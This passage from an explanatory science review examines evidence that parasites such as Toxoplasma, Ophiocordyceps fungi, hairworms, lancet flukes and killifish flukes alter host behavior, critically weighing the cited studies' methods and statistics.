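Latifi and Flegr describe research in which infected students were more likely to study business, and infected professionals were more likely to have started a company. Countries with more infection also had more entrepreneurial activity. The researchers attributed this to a weaker fear of failure, which would resemble the weaker fear of cats in infected rats. But entrepreneurs differ from other people in many ways, as countries differ from each other, and those differences could explain the correlations.

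Pang, Valente and colleagues (2026), in *Does Toxoplasma gondii infection have a causal impact on human psychopathology?*, used people's genes to avoid some of these problems. Their method, Mendelian randomization, relies on parents passing gene variants to their children at random. Upbringing and mental illness cannot change which variants a person inherits. Some variants seem to make people slightly more likely to have *Toxoplasma* antibodies, or to have more of them. If infection makes people take risks, these variants should be more common among risk-takers.

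One study found that *Toxoplasma* had no effect on risk-taking, with an odds ratio of 1.00. The test was weak because it relied on antibody levels, which partly reflect the strength of a person's immune response, and on a single question about whether people considered themselves risk-takers. Still, the claim that *Toxoplasma* makes people entrepreneurs is the weakest of these.

### Schizophrenia

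Schizophrenia has been studied the longest. An early meta-analysis of 23 studies, cited in *Toxoplasma Infection and Later Development of Schizophrenia in Mothers*, gave an odds ratio of 2.73. *Seroepidemiology of Toxoplasma gondii Infection in Psychiatric Inpatients and Healthy Controls* (Zakerzadeh Khoshroudi, Shahini and colleagues, 2026) reports that later analyses that corrected for publication bias lowered it to between 1.81 and 1.91. The same study, conducted in northern Iran, found antibodies in 39 percent of psychiatric inpatients and 47 percent of healthy people, but only 18 of the 100 patients had schizophrenia or a related disorder. Infection also rose with age, from 5 percent in people aged 20 or younger to 72 percent in those over 50, so a study that did not match patients and controls by age could easily find a false link.

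*Evidence of increased exposure to Toxoplasma gondii* (Yolken, Torrey and Dickerson, 2017) reports an odds ratio of 2.44 for exposure in people whose psychosis had begun recently, but no increase in people with established schizophrenia. This is puzzling if the parasite causes the illness, because the infection lasts for life.

Among the Danish donors, infection was associated with an odds ratio of 1.47 for schizophrenia and related disorders. When Sølvsten Burgdorf and colleagues counted only people diagnosed after giving blood, infected donors had 2.78 times the risk of uninfected donors. They regard this as evidence that the parasite helps cause schizophrenia, but there were only 28 such cases, and early symptoms can precede a diagnosis by years. Sugden and colleagues found a ratio of 1.31, which was not statistically significant, although schizophrenia was unusually common among the people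 they could not test for the parasite.

In contrast, a genetic study by Pang and colleagues found no effect of infection on schizophrenia, and its results make an odds ratio above 1.18 unlikely. It also found no sign that schizophrenia leads to infection. However, this odds ratio compares people with a higher and lower inherited tendency to have antibodies, while the earlier figures compare infected and uninfected people, so they are not directly comparable. The study also had infection data on only 8,735 people and had to include genetic variants with weak links to infection, which can hide a real effect.

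Of all the claimed links with infection, the one with schizophrenia has the most evidence, but whether the parasite causes any schizophrenia is unresolved. A large effect now looks unlikely. Israel and colleagues note that settling such questions would ultimately take trials that test whether treating the infection changes people's health or behavior.

### The harm that is certain

*Toxoplasma* harms some people, whatever it does to their behavior. Infection before birth can damage a child's brain and eyes. In people with weakened immune systems, such as AIDS patients, parasites that have been dormant in the brain for years can start multiplying again and cause fatal inflammation. In a mouse, long-lived cysts help the parasite survive until a cat eats the mouse. The same cysts form in people, where they are unlikely to help the parasite reach a cat.

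## Control of time and place: fungi that make ants climb and bite

*Toxoplasma* can stay in a rodent's brain for life and get into a cat whenever one catches the rodent. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* depends more on when and where its host, a carpenter ant, dies. The stalk that releases its sexual spores grows only after the ant's death. To grow properly, it needs the body to stay in one place for weeks, off the ground, in cool and humid air. Shortly before death, the infected ant climbs a small plant away from its nest and bites into it. The ant's actions happen in a useful order, at a regular hour and in a suitable place, so this case looks more like a plan than most.

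*O. unilateralis* is a group of closely related fungi, most of which specialize in one species of ant. Their effects differ in details such as the hour when the ants bite.

### From spore to spore

An ant picks up the fungus when a spore sticks to its outer covering and grows through it. Inside the ant, the fungus multiplies as separate, yeast-like cells. Dopp and de Bekker (2025), in *Insect circadian plasticity as a proposed target*, describe how the ant then stops foraging at its usual hours, becomes overactive, wanders and loses contact with its nestmates. After two or three weeks, it climbs and bites. By then it has left the nest, where other ants would soon remove its body if it died there.

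Most of the fungus's development happens after the ant dies. Andersen, Gerritsma and colleagues (2009), in *The Life of a Dead Ant*, photographed 24 newly dead ants in a Thai rainforest every day for nine days. Within a day, fungal threads grew out through the body's soft joints and fastened the feet to the leaf. A stalk began to emerge from the back of the head as early as the second day. After a week or more, when the stalk was about 10 millimeters long and nearly twice the length of the ant, it started to form the plate that releases sexual spores.

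The spores are heavy and mostly land within about a square meter below the body. Few host ants pass through that area, because they live in the canopy. In three months of fieldwork, the researchers found only three host ant trails on the ground. A body that stays in place and releases spores for a long time therefore gives the fungus more chances to infect a passing ant.

### Where the ants die

Andersen and colleagues recorded where the fungus had killed 51 of these canopy ants, *Camponotus leonardi*. All were on the undersides of leaves, and 98 percent were on a vein. They were an average of 25 centimeters above the ground and tended to be on the north-northwest side of the plant.

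The researchers call these locations very precise. That is fair for the underside of the leaf and the vein, but less so for the height. Later work quotes the height as 25 centimeters plus or minus 3, but this margin is the standard error, which describes uncertainty about the average. To get the standard deviation, which describes how much individual ants varied, multiply the standard error by the square root of the number of ants:

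2.46 × √51 ≈ 17.6 centimeters

An ant at 10 or 40 centimeters would not have been unusual. The compass direction also varied a lot. On a scale from 0 (no preferred direction) to 1 (every ant on the same side), the ants scored 0.32.

The fungus occasionally infects ants of another genus, *Polyrhachis*. These ants also bit leaves, but at an average height of 78 centimeters and with even more variation. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the fungus is less well adapted to this rare host.

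To test whether location matters, the team moved newly dead ants. They put 16 on the ground, and 14 disappeared within a day, probably because of scavengers or heavy rain. The fungus grew abnormally on the other two before they disappeared too. The team fixed another seven, still on their leaves, to a sheltered board 15 meters up in the canopy, where conditions were hotter, drier and more variable. All seven stayed in place, but the fungus grew abnormally, stopped by the end of the second week and never produced a stalk.

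This is good evidence that the fungus benefits when ants die low in the vegetation, which is evidence most claims of manipulation lack. It does not show that 25 centimeters is better than 60, or that the side of the plant matters. The team also did not move any ants and return them to their usual height, which would have shown whether handling alone harmed the fungus.

### Falling, climbing and biting

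For *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (2011), Hughes, Andersen and colleagues watched live ants in the same forest. Healthy workers travel along trails, so the team searched for ants walking alone on low plants. They found 21, all between 9:30 and 12:45, and later confirmed that all of them had the fungus.

They followed 12 of these ants for about 20 hours in total. The ants had irregular convulsions, which often made them fall to the ground. After a fall, they always started walking again and climbed another small plant. For comparison, the team took 13 ants from a trail and put them on the ground. A spider ate one, and the others took a median of 28 minutes to reach a tree trunk and climb back toward the canopy.

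Infected ants crossed an average of 99 leaves before biting one. They seemed to walk at random and bit within three meters of where Hughes and colleagues had first seen them. The team found no sign that the ants measured their height or compared leaves. An ant that keeps falling and climbing small plants will stay near the ground, so it can die at a suitable height even if nothing in the ant or the fungus represents that height. The wide variation in biting height fits this explanation.

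Hughes and colleagues think the convulsions evolved because they keep the ant from returning to the canopy. But the convulsions could also be a symptom of a body full of fungus, and keeping the ant out of the canopy could be a lucky by-product.

The team recorded the time of 16 bites, which clustered around solar noon. The ants went from wandering to biting within minutes. Veins form ridges on the underside of a leaf, and the researchers suggest that feeling a ridge triggers the bite. They could not explain why the ants favored the north-northwest side.

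An infected ant's jaws lock after it bites a leaf, though a few hours earlier it could still use them to clean its legs and antennae. Thin sections through the heads of ten biting ants showed fungal cells between the fibers of the jaw muscles. Many of the fibers had stretched or come loose. The ant can take as long as six hours to die, and the muscle damage keeps it attached to the leaf afterward.

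### Looking for the signal to climb

Not every species of the fungus usually makes ants bite around noon. In *Gene expression during zombie ant biting behavior*, laboratory ants infected with a fungus from South Carolina had bitten by three hours after the lights came on. Ants infected with a Florida species start even earlier. In *Consequences of "zombie-making" and generalist fungal pathogens on carpenter ant microbiota*, Vermeulen, Forsman and de Bekker (2024) kept these ants in an incubator with 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness. The ants usually began to climb and bite two to six hours before the lights came on. By then they had spent at least six hours in the dark at a steady temperature, so a change in light or warmth could not have been the immediate trigger, and something in the ant or the fungus had to keep time.

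Light may still affect where ants die. In *Do zombie ant fungi turn their hosts into light seekers?*, Andriolli, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019) studied another host, *Camponotus atriceps*, at sites where many infected ants die. They shaded half of each site with screens. Fewer newly dead ants appeared in the shaded halves, and those that did seemed to have climbed higher. Fewer of the shaded ants produced the fungal structures that release spores.

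These results fit the idea that infected ants climb until they reach enough light, but they don't prove it. The screens also slightly raised the humidity and made it more stable, which could affect both the ants and the fungus. Researchers could separate these effects by putting ants in a chamber and changing only the direction of the light, as in the caterpillar experiments. In the Florida species, light is unlikely to guide the start of the climb, at least in an incubator, because the ants start in the dark.

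### Around the brain but not in it

*Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks* (Fredericksen and colleagues, 2017) reports that ants infected with *O. unilateralis* had fungal cells throughout the body but none in the brain. The cells had invaded muscle fibers and joined into networks around the muscles. The researchers inferred that the fungus controls the ant from outside the brain.

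The images show where the fungus is, but not which signals reach the brain. A chemical released elsewhere in the head could affect nerve cells as a drug does. Hughes, who worked on the study, noted in *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite* (2017) that the brain may be chemically altered. An ant needs a working nervous system to walk up a stem, and Hughes proposed that the fungus keeps the brain intact so that the ant survives long enough to bite.

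Vermeulen and colleagues infected the same species of ant with *Beauveria bassiana*, a fungus that attacks many kinds of insects. A quarter of the ants were dead within 4 days, compared with 19 days for *Ophiocordyceps*. Shortly before death, ants with *Beauveria* could walk only a few steps without falling over, and they did not climb and bite. So not every deadly fungal infection makes this ant climb, though *Beauveria* may leave it too little time or working muscle to do so.

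### Chemical differences and demonstrated causes

In *Multiomic interpretation of fungus-infected ant metabolomes during manipulated summit disease*, Will, Attardo and de Bekker (2023) looked for chemicals that might cause the climb. They compared the heads of 20 healthy ants with those of 20 infected ants that had begun climbing or biting. They measured about 12,000 chemical signals, roughly 60 percent of which differed between the groups. They combined these results with earlier measurements of gene activity to find processes that appeared altered in both.

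The combined data suggest that infected ants make and use dopamine differently. Dopamine affects movement and biting in some insects. The team did not directly detect dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, but inferred the changes from related chemicals and from genes involved in making or responding to these substances.

These findings are all correlations. The infected heads contained fungus and came from dying ants, so many differences would be expected even if none of them caused climbing. Comparing climbing ants with ants dying of *Beauveria* would help rule out general effects of fatal infection. To show causation, researchers would still have to change one of the chemicals and see whether the ants behaved differently.

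Beckerson, Werner and colleagues (2025) did this kind of experiment with one small fungal protein in *The First of Us*. The protein's gene is about 350 times as active while the ant is climbing as when the fungus grows in laboratory culture. In yeast and roundworms, the protein attached to scramblases, proteins that move fatty molecules across cell membranes. Some scramblases also help nerve cells release signaling chemicals.

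The team then injected the fungal protein into healthy ants. These ants spent more time than control ants near pads soaked in citronella oil, an insect repellent, which suggests they could not smell it as well. Reducing the activity of the ant's own scramblase gene had a similar effect. The injected ants also touched other ants less with their antennae and clustered less with nestmates. Some attacked their nestmates, perhaps because they did not recognize them.

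This shows that the fungal protein can change an ant's behavior. It could help explain why infected ants lose contact with the colony, but the experiment did not make ants climb or bite. It also does not show that the protein is necessary in a real infection. To test that, researchers would have to disable its gene in the fungus and see whether infected ants still withdrew from their nestmates, much as Hoover and colleagues disabled *egt* in the gypsy moth virus. *Ophiocordyceps* is hard to alter genetically, so Beckerson and colleagues used yeast and roundworms instead. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

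### The nerve circuit behind a fly's last walk

Biologists know more about the role of the host's nervous system when the fungus *Entomophthora muscae* infects flies. The fungus grows in the fly's blood and consumes the fly's fat first. The fly then climbs, sticks itself down by its mouthparts, raises its wings and dies. Afterward, the fungus grows out through the body and shoots spores into the air.

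In *Neural mechanisms of parasite-induced summiting behavior in 'zombie' Drosophila*, Elya, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2023) studied this in fruit flies, whose nerve cells and genes researchers can switch off selectively. They filmed each fly in a narrow chamber 65 millimeters long, tilted at 30 degrees, with food at the bottom. About two and a half hours before death, infected flies began walking more and moved up the chamber. Their average speed rose from 0.18 to 0.87 millimeters per second.

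The main change in the flies' behavior was a burst of walking, which was not always upward. The flies had been staying near food at one end of the chamber, so more walking took them toward the other end. When the chamber lay flat, they walked away from the food in much the same way, and when the food was at the top, they moved down. They may also have a weak upward preference, because in a longer, tilted chamber with food in the middle, they moved slightly upward on average.

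Flies killed by hunger or thirst had no such burst of walking, so it is not a general feature of dying. Infected flies that got no sugar on their last day also lacked the burst but still died at the usual hour, which means the time of death doesn't depend on the walking.

To find the neurons involved, Elya and colleagues blocked the output of different groups of neurons, using 103 genetically different lines of flies. Most of the blocks had no clear effect, but the burst depended on a set of clock neurons (DN1p) that help adjust daily activity to outside conditions. It also depended on neurons that connect the brain to the corpora allata, a pair of glands that make juvenile hormone, which affects development and behavior in insects. In the proposed route, the clock neurons signal through the connecting neurons to the glands, which release the hormone and make the fly walk.

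Fungal cells had invaded the brain region where the first two groups of neurons meet. The connecting neurons and the glands still looked intact, but the blood-brain barrier had become leakier. When the researchers transferred blood from climbing flies into flies that were not climbing, the recipients also had a burst of walking, so something in the blood can cause this behavior. The fungus might make this substance, or the fly might make it in response to infection.

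Parts of the circuit are still unclear. Dopp and de Bekker point out that reducing two chemical signals made by the clock neurons weakened the behavior, but flies lacking the receptors for those signals behaved almost normally. The circuit also does not account for the other two actions, extending the mouthparts and lifting the wings.

Biologists have traced much of the fly's circuit but have not identified the fungal gene that activates it. They have also found a fungal protein that affects the ant's behavior, but they have not found a circuit for climbing or biting.

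### Why unrelated parasites cause climbing

The ant fungus and the fly fungus both cause summit disease, though their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago, according to Hughes and colleagues. Baculoviruses, which are not fungi, also cause it. De Bekker, Beckerson and Elya (2021) note in *Mechanisms behind the Madness* that many fungi of this kind make insects more active, bring them to a raised place and leave them in a posture that helps spread spores, all at particular times of day.

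Repeated evolution is one of Poulin's criteria for an adaptation, and here it supports the idea that height often helps parasites that spread from a dead insect's body. The reason may differ between parasites. A virus drips onto leaves, the fly fungus shoots spores into the air, and the ant fungus needs a cool, humid place to grow.

Differences within *Ophiocordyceps* add to the evidence, because the biting behavior has changed in a way that suits the fungus. In temperate forests, where leaves can fall before the fungus finishes developing, infected ants bite twigs instead. *Evaluating the tradeoffs of a generalist parasitoid fungus, Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* describes an analysis that found leaf biting was probably the older behavior and twig biting arose in temperate regions by convergent evolution. Leaf biting is also ancient, since fossil leaves 48 million years old have marks like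 those infected ants leave today.

The hosts could also explain the convergence. Insects already climb, and their internal clocks control when they walk, so many different disturbances might make them climb. Dopp and de Bekker propose that unrelated parasites exploit the flexibility of the host's clock, which can adjust activity to food, temperature and other conditions. This would explain why similar behavior keeps appearing, but most of the detailed evidence comes from flies.

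Disrupting an insect's hormones does not always make it climb. Masoudi and colleagues describe a fungus, *Metarhizium rileyi*, that disables the same molting hormone in caterpillars as the baculovirus enzyme EGT. The fungus does not seem to cause summit disease.

### A timed sequence from a few triggers

An infection can produce a sequence of actions if each step creates the conditions for the next. Suppose the ant becomes restless once the fungus has grown enough. Restlessness takes the ant away from its trail, and convulsions keep it low. A raised leaf vein sets off a bite, damaged muscles keep the jaws closed, and death lets the fungus start growing its stalk. Biologists have not established every link, but no step requires the fungus to represent the final result.

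Two separate conditions could determine the day and the hour when an infected ant climbs. The conference abstract *Visualizing the behavior of zombie ant parasites* infers that manipulation depends on the fungus reaching a suitable stage of development and spreading far enough through the ant. If climbing also requires a certain hour on a biological clock, the ant will climb at the first such hour after the fungus is ready.

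Vermeulen and colleagues saw the Florida ants begin climbing and biting over about a week, from day 21 to day 28, but nearly always in the hours before dawn. A clock that allows climbing only at a certain hour would produce roughly this pattern. In an invented example, the clock allows climbing only at 4 in the morning. An ant whose fungus is ready at 3 in the afternoon on day 21 then climbs on day 22, and one whose fungus is ready at 8 in the evening on day 24 climbs on day 25.

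Infected flies keep dying at a regular hour even in constant darkness, so a clock is involved, but it could belong to the fly or the fungus. *Biological clock found in fungal parasite sheds more light on 'zombie ants'* (2017) reports that *Ophiocordyceps* has its own clock. According to Dopp and de Bekker, disrupting flies' DN1p neurons affected climbing, but disrupting the neurons that keep a daily rhythm going without outside cues did not have the same effect. The fungus's clock might therefore set the hour, and the fly's DN1p neurons might help turn the signal into walking.

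Selection can improve such a sequence one step at a time. A fungus that makes its ant bite inside the nest, or kills the ant before it bites, has fewer descendants than one that makes the ant leave the nest, then bite, then die.

The sequence also fails often, at least in the laboratory. Of the 39 infected ants that survived the initial injection in Will and colleagues' study, 16 died of the fungus without being seen to climb and bite. Like the caterpillar virus, the fungus has no alternative when the sequence fails.

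## Following a cue without having a goal: hairworms and lancet flukes

Some parasites seem to have more definite aims than the ant fungus. Crickets and mantids carrying hairworms jump into water, which the worms must reach to mate. Ants carrying lancet flukes bite onto plants in the cool hours when deer graze. It is natural to say the cricket is looking for water, or the fluke is waiting for a deer.

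This way of talking confuses pursuing an outcome with following a cue. An animal pursues an outcome if its behavior depends on whether the outcome occurs. It tries another way when one fails, and stops once it succeeds. An animal follows a cue if it responds to a signal that used to accompany the outcome, whether or not the outcome follows this time. The two look the same as long as cue and outcome occur together, so we can tell them apart by seeing what the animal does when the cue appears without the outcome.

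Suppose a thirsty hiker and an infected mantid both head for a shiny surface that turns out to be a dry road. The mistake alone is little evidence that the mantid lacks the goal of finding water, because people misread cues too. But the hiker will notice that the road is dry and look for water elsewhere. If the mantid stays on the road, it was probably responding to the shine rather than looking for water.

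### Why hairworms need water

Hairworms spend part of their lives in water and part inside hosts on land, as *Dehydration does not drive host behavioural manipulation by hairworms* (Coates, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) explains. The adults live freely in water, where they mate and the females lay strings of eggs. The larvae settle on the bottom, and young aquatic insects swallow them. When these insects become adults and leave the water, they carry the larvae onto land. A cricket or mantid that eats one of the insects swallows the larvae too. One species grows to 10 centimeters or more inside a cricket less than a centimeter long, and then has to get back to water.

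The worm does best if its host jumps into water that lasts longer than a puddle, because the worm's eggs and larvae also need water until aquatic insects have eaten them and flown off.

*Do hairworms (Nematomorpha) manipulate the water seeking behaviour of their terrestrial hosts?* describes two years of observations at an open-air swimming pool, where insects of nine species jumped in and released worms. In experiments, infected wood crickets were also more likely than uninfected ones to jump into water. The pool is a mild example of a cue without its usual outcome, because it has water but probably few of the aquatic insects that the larvae need.

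### Ponds, puddles and asphalt

A clearer case comes from tree-dwelling mantids. Sawada, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, studied how light from different surfaces affects them. Sunlight vibrates in many directions, but light reflected from a smooth surface such as water vibrates mostly horizontally. Light with a preferred direction is called polarized, and the degree of polarization runs from 0 percent (no preferred direction) to 100 percent (all in one direction). Earlier work had found that horizontally polarized light attracts infected mantids.

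The team measured the light from 30 natural bodies of water in places where hairworms live, and from asphalt roads nearby:

| Surface | Average degree of polarization | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting water | 38.1% | 10.2 |
| Temporary water | 12.7% | 11.5 |
| Asphalt road | 30.2% | 10.9 |

Lasting water tends to be deeper and darker, so the light it reflects is more strongly polarized. Brightness was a poor guide because lasting and temporary water overlapped too much. Sawada and colleagues calculated that a natural body of water was more likely than not to be a lasting one if its degree of polarization was above 23 percent, a threshold the average road also exceeded.

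They then gave infected mantids a choice between two horizontally polarized lights, with degrees of polarization from 15 to 100 percent, and the mantids were more likely to go to the more strongly polarized one. In a 20-meter-long greenhouse, the team also set out four pools with degrees of polarization of 2, 23, 43 and 61 percent. Infected mantids entered the 2 percent pool less often than the more strongly polarizing ones. The pools also differed in depth, but depth cannot explain the choice between lights. In a forest without roads, this attraction would lead a mantid to water, usually water that does not soon dry up.

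Near roads, it often does not. At sites in Taiwan and Japan, more than 80 percent of the mantids on asphalt had hairworms, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those in trees. Infected mantids therefore outnumbered uninfected ones by at least 4 to 1 on the roads, while uninfected ones outnumbered infected ones by at least 4 to 1 in the trees. If the team was equally likely to catch both kinds, the odds of being on a road rather than in a tree were at least 4 × 4 = 16 times higher for an infected mantid.

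To test whether infected mantids come down from the trees and reach roads only by chance as they wander, the team put four mock roads in the greenhouse. One was asphalt, with a degree of polarization of 30.7 percent, and three were cement of different colors, with degrees from 2.8 to 18.6 percent. Infected mantids walked on the asphalt more often than on any cement road. Because only one surface was asphalt, its texture or warmth could have contributed, but strong polarization had also attracted mantids in the other tests.

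### The evolutionary trap

Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which a once reliable cue now leads an organism to act against its own reproduction. They know of many such traps for free-living animals, but Sawada and colleagues describe this one as the first for a parasite. The mantid sees the road, and the worm inside it loses its chance to mate. The team found more than 100 dead worms on about 500 meters of road in Osaka in 2021, and more than 100 again in 2022. Some mantids on roads had been run over, perhaps before they could have left. Others were exhausted, which suggests that they stayed even though they had not reached water.

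For most of the worms' history, a surface that reflected strongly polarized light was very likely to be water, so worms whose hosts moved toward such light left more descendants. Selection could not favor worms whose hosts distinguished water from asphalt, because there was no asphalt. The behavior therefore fits past conditions, and an infected mantid still moves toward strongly polarized light when it comes from a road. Only selection on later generations of worms can correct this.

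Selection may not remove the attraction. Suppose that 5 in 100 worms reach lasting water when their hosts wander at random, and that attraction to polarized light brings 50 in 100 hosts to a strongly polarizing surface (both figures are invented). If half of those surfaces are now roads, 25 in 100 worms reach water, which is half as many as before the roads but five times as many as without the attraction. Selection would act against the attraction only if more than nine-tenths of the surfaces were roads. If a variant appeared whose host also needed a second sign of water, it would do better than either.

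Sawada and colleagues do not know whether roads are reducing hairworm populations or whether the worms are evolving in response.

### Crickets that are not thirsty

If hairworms made their hosts thirsty, at least the hosts would have a goal, because a thirsty animal looks for water and stops when it has drunk enough. Biologists had suspected that hairworms cause thirst, partly because infected crickets have less brain taurine, which helps regulate the brain's water balance.

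Coates and colleagues compared infected house crickets with uninfected ones that had gone without water. In a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of one arm, neither group preferred that arm from a meter away. When they reached the water, both groups were more likely than ordinary crickets to respond to it. The thirsty crickets held their heads in the water, often for more than five seconds, but were no more likely than ordinary crickets to go in. Every infected cricket that responded went right in.

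The team also measured proteins in the crickets' blood. Infection changed the amounts of 27 proteins and thirst changed 17, with none in common. This is weaker evidence than the behavior because the team detected 134 proteins in the infection experiment and 388 in the thirst experiment, so many of the proteins could not have been found to change in both. Changes in the brain may also not show up in the blood.

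In the maze, infected crickets went into water when they came to it but did not find it from a meter away, so "water-seeking", the usual name for this behavior, is rather misleading. One hypothesis is that infection first makes a cricket wander, which raises its chances of coming across water, and then makes it go in. The maze may also have lacked a cue that crickets use outdoors.

Light could be that cue. At night, a pond in a dark forest is brighter than its surroundings because it lies open to the sky and reflects it. Ponton, Otálora-Luna and colleagues (2011), in *Water-seeking behavior in worm-infected crickets and reversibility of parasitic manipulation*, put wood crickets on a ball that turned under their feet, so they could walk while staying in place. Each cricket had two minutes of darkness, two minutes of light reflected from a sheet of foil, and two more minutes of darkness. All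 27 infected crickets walked toward the light at least some of the time, while 14 of the 27 uninfected ones never did. Infected crickets with painted-over eyes were not attracted to the light. Neither were 12 uninfected crickets that had gone two days without water, although two days may have been too short to make them thirsty.

Ponton and colleagues also put infected crickets in water so that the worms came out, then tested the crickets again. The light still attracted them after three hours but not after 20, though at 20 hours they still tended to walk farther and faster than uninfected crickets. A cricket that doesn't drown can live for months after losing its worm.

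This recovery helps rule out the possibility that the infected crickets had always been attracted to light. The team had caught them on concrete outside the forest, where 69 of 70 crickets had worms, and had caught the uninfected ones inside the forest. If the crickets on the concrete had already been attracted to light before infection, they should have remained so after the worm left. Unlike the lasting change in Ingram's mice, the crickets' attraction to light seems to depend on the parasite's presence.

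### Earwigs with a different worm

Some nematodes, or roundworms, also have to leave an insect in water or very wet ground. They belong to a different phylum (a main division of the animal kingdom) from hairworms and seem to have evolved the same effect on host behavior independently. In *Revealing the genetic mechanisms underpinning the parasite-induced water-seeking behaviour of insects*, Bhattarai, Doherty and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of this effect in European earwigs infected with the nematode *Mermis nigrescens*. They measured gene activity in the heads of uninfected earwigs and of earwigs whose worms were under 2 millimeters long, 7 to 9 millimeters long, or coming out in water.

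Only six genes differed in activity between earwigs with small worms and those with larger ones. Between earwigs with larger worms and those at the final stage, 233 genes differed, 187 of which were more active at the final stage. Gene activity in the worms changed too, with increases in genes for moving and secreting substances. This fits a change in behavior that begins when the worm is mature, rather than one that builds up as the earwig gets sicker.

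We cannot tell from this study which of these changes sends an earwig into water. It sampled only three or four animals at each stage, and the last group was already in the water with a worm breaking out, which could by itself alter the activity of many genes. The researchers link the behavior to signaling and sensory genes in the earwig, but for several groups of genes they found such links only after loosening their statistical threshold.

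### Ants that let go when it gets warm

A grazing mammal passes the lancet fluke's eggs in its dung, and a land snail eats them. The larvae multiply in the snail and come out in balls of slime, which ants eat. Usually one larva then settles in the subesophageal ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells in the ant's head that helps control the jaws. The others form cysts in the abdomen and stay there.

In *3D virtual histology at the host/parasite interface*, Martín-Vega, Garbout and colleagues (2018) made detailed X-ray scans of 12 heads from infected ants and 6 from uninfected ones. The infected ants were all caught while biting onto flowers, and each had at least one larva at the front of the ganglion. Five abdomens contained between 6 and 98 cysts each. A close-up of one head showed the larva's mouth sucker touching the nerve tissue. Another head had three larvae, and only the one farthest forward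 touched the tissue with its sucker.

The nerve cells that drive the jaw-closing muscles have branches in the same region, so the larva is well placed to affect biting. But it stays there even when the ant isn't biting. Ants that Martín-Vega's colleagues had marked went back to the nest, worked normally and returned to the same petal the next day. In cool weather, ants could stay attached for up to a week.

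Most infected ants bite onto plants early and late in the day, which looks like a schedule matched to grazing. Gasque and Fredensborg tested this in a Danish forest over 13 days spread across a year (*Expression of trematode-induced zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature*, 2023). They counted 1,264 biting ants and marked 172 of them. Of the 174 biting ants they dissected, 97 percent had flukes, but none of the 80 ants they took from the nests did.

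Time of day had no significant effect on biting once temperature was accounted for. Each extra degree Celsius lowered the odds that an ant was biting by about 10 percent. On warm days, ants let go and bit again as the temperature changed. In the cool weather of late September and October, up to a third stayed attached through all the day's observations.

Outdoors, temperature changes along with many other things, but infected ants also respond to it in a laboratory. Li, Goater and Wasmuth (2026), in *Ant brain metabolomics reveals contrasting purine and amine dynamics*, moved ants between chambers at 10 and 25 degrees. On one day, 38 of the 57 infected ants in a cold chamber bit onto plants, though no animal was there to eat them, and most attached ants let go in the warm chamber.

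Gasque and Fredensborg think this response helps the fluke in two ways. It keeps the ant attached around dawn and dusk, when it is cool and deer are active, and it gets the ant out of the midday sun, which might kill both the ant and its flukes. So an ant that stays attached through a cool October day may not be making a mistake like the mantid's, because it is in no danger from heat and a deer has longer to swallow it. Researchers would have to count the infected ants that grazing animals swallow on warm and cool days to find out how well temperature works as a cue.

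Biting and letting go may have different chemical causes. Li and colleagues found 190 percent more adenosine in the brains of attached ants than in uninfected ants under the same conditions. Adenosine helps regulate sleep in insects. At 25 degrees, infected ants instead had 22 percent less serotonin and 16 percent less tyramine, another signaling chemical. But an attached ant does not move or eat for hours, so the extra adenosine might result from its stillness rather than cause it.

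### Fish that birds catch more often

For a fluke in California killifish, researchers have measured how often the next host eats the present one, which is the most important measure for a parasite like this. *Euhaplorchis californiensis* passes from a marsh snail to a killifish, where it forms cysts on the brain, and then to a fish-eating bird. In *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation*, Lafferty and Morris (1996) watched fish in an aquarium and counted movements that might attract a bird's attention, such as dashing to the surface or turning a shiny side upward. Infected fish averaged 21 of these movements in half an hour, and uninfected fish averaged 5.3.

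The researchers then put 95 infected and 53 uninfected fish into each of two pens in a lagoon. They covered one pen with netting to keep birds out and left the other open. After 20 days, the covered pen had lost four infected and three uninfected fish, and the open pen had lost 51 infected and four uninfected fish. Subtracting the covered pen's losses from the open pen's leaves 47 of 91 infected fish and 1 of 50 uninfected fish eaten by birds. Lafferty and Morris estimated that an infected fish was 31 times as likely to be eaten as an uninfected one, or 10 times as likely if birds took every fish missing from the open pen.

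The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the larger estimate depends on the one uninfected fish that birds ate. If they had eaten two, the estimate would have been roughly half as large. The infected and uninfected fish also came from different places, and the infected ones had a second kind of fluke in the liver. But differences between places cannot explain why birds ate 37 of the 46 infected fish with the most brain cysts and only 10 of the 45 with fewer.

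In *Experimental Infections with Euhaplorchis californiensis and a Small Cyathocotylid Increase Conspicuous Behaviors* (2023), Weinersmith, Nadler and colleagues avoided these problems by raising killifish from eggs and infecting some of them once or twice a week. The brain fluke made fish 1.8 times as conspicuous across all the measurements. The total number of conspicuous movements rose only 1.4-fold, compared with fourfold in 1996, and most of the effects on single behaviors were not statistically reliable. A different fluke that lives in muscle had at least as large an effect overall, so a parasite does not have to be in the brain to make a fish more conspicuous.

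Weinersmith and colleagues suggest that their fish were too calm to show the fluke's main effect, which may occur when something frightens the fish, as an attacking bird would. They filmed young fish behind curtains with nobody in the room, while Lafferty and Morris sat near the tank and netted fish out of it one by one. This explanation fits Hafer-Hahmann's finding that, across many parasitic worms, effects on hosts were stronger when the right predator was present. Hafer-Hahmann also found that mature worms reliably made hosts easier to catch, while immature ones had little or no consistent effect.

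As with the ant fungus, conditions like these could trigger a behavior even if the parasite has no goal. Infected killifish also dash to the surface in an aquarium, where no bird can eat them.

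## Chemical routes from parasite to host behavior

When an insect infected with a hairworm walks into a pond, its own nervous system coordinates its legs. If parasites mostly switch on, block or mistime behavior their hosts already have, a few molecules could produce a complex result that helps the parasite.

Neuromodulators are obvious candidates for how parasites change host behavior. These chemicals, such as dopamine, serotonin and octopamine (common in insects and crustaceans), adjust how whole groups of nerve cells respond. They can make an animal more likely to walk, hide or clean itself without specifying the individual movements.

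### The cockroach that does not start walking

When a jewel wasp stings a cockroach in the head, the cockroach grooms itself for 20 to 30 minutes and then hardly ever starts walking for days. The wasp leads it by an antenna to a nest and lays an egg on it.

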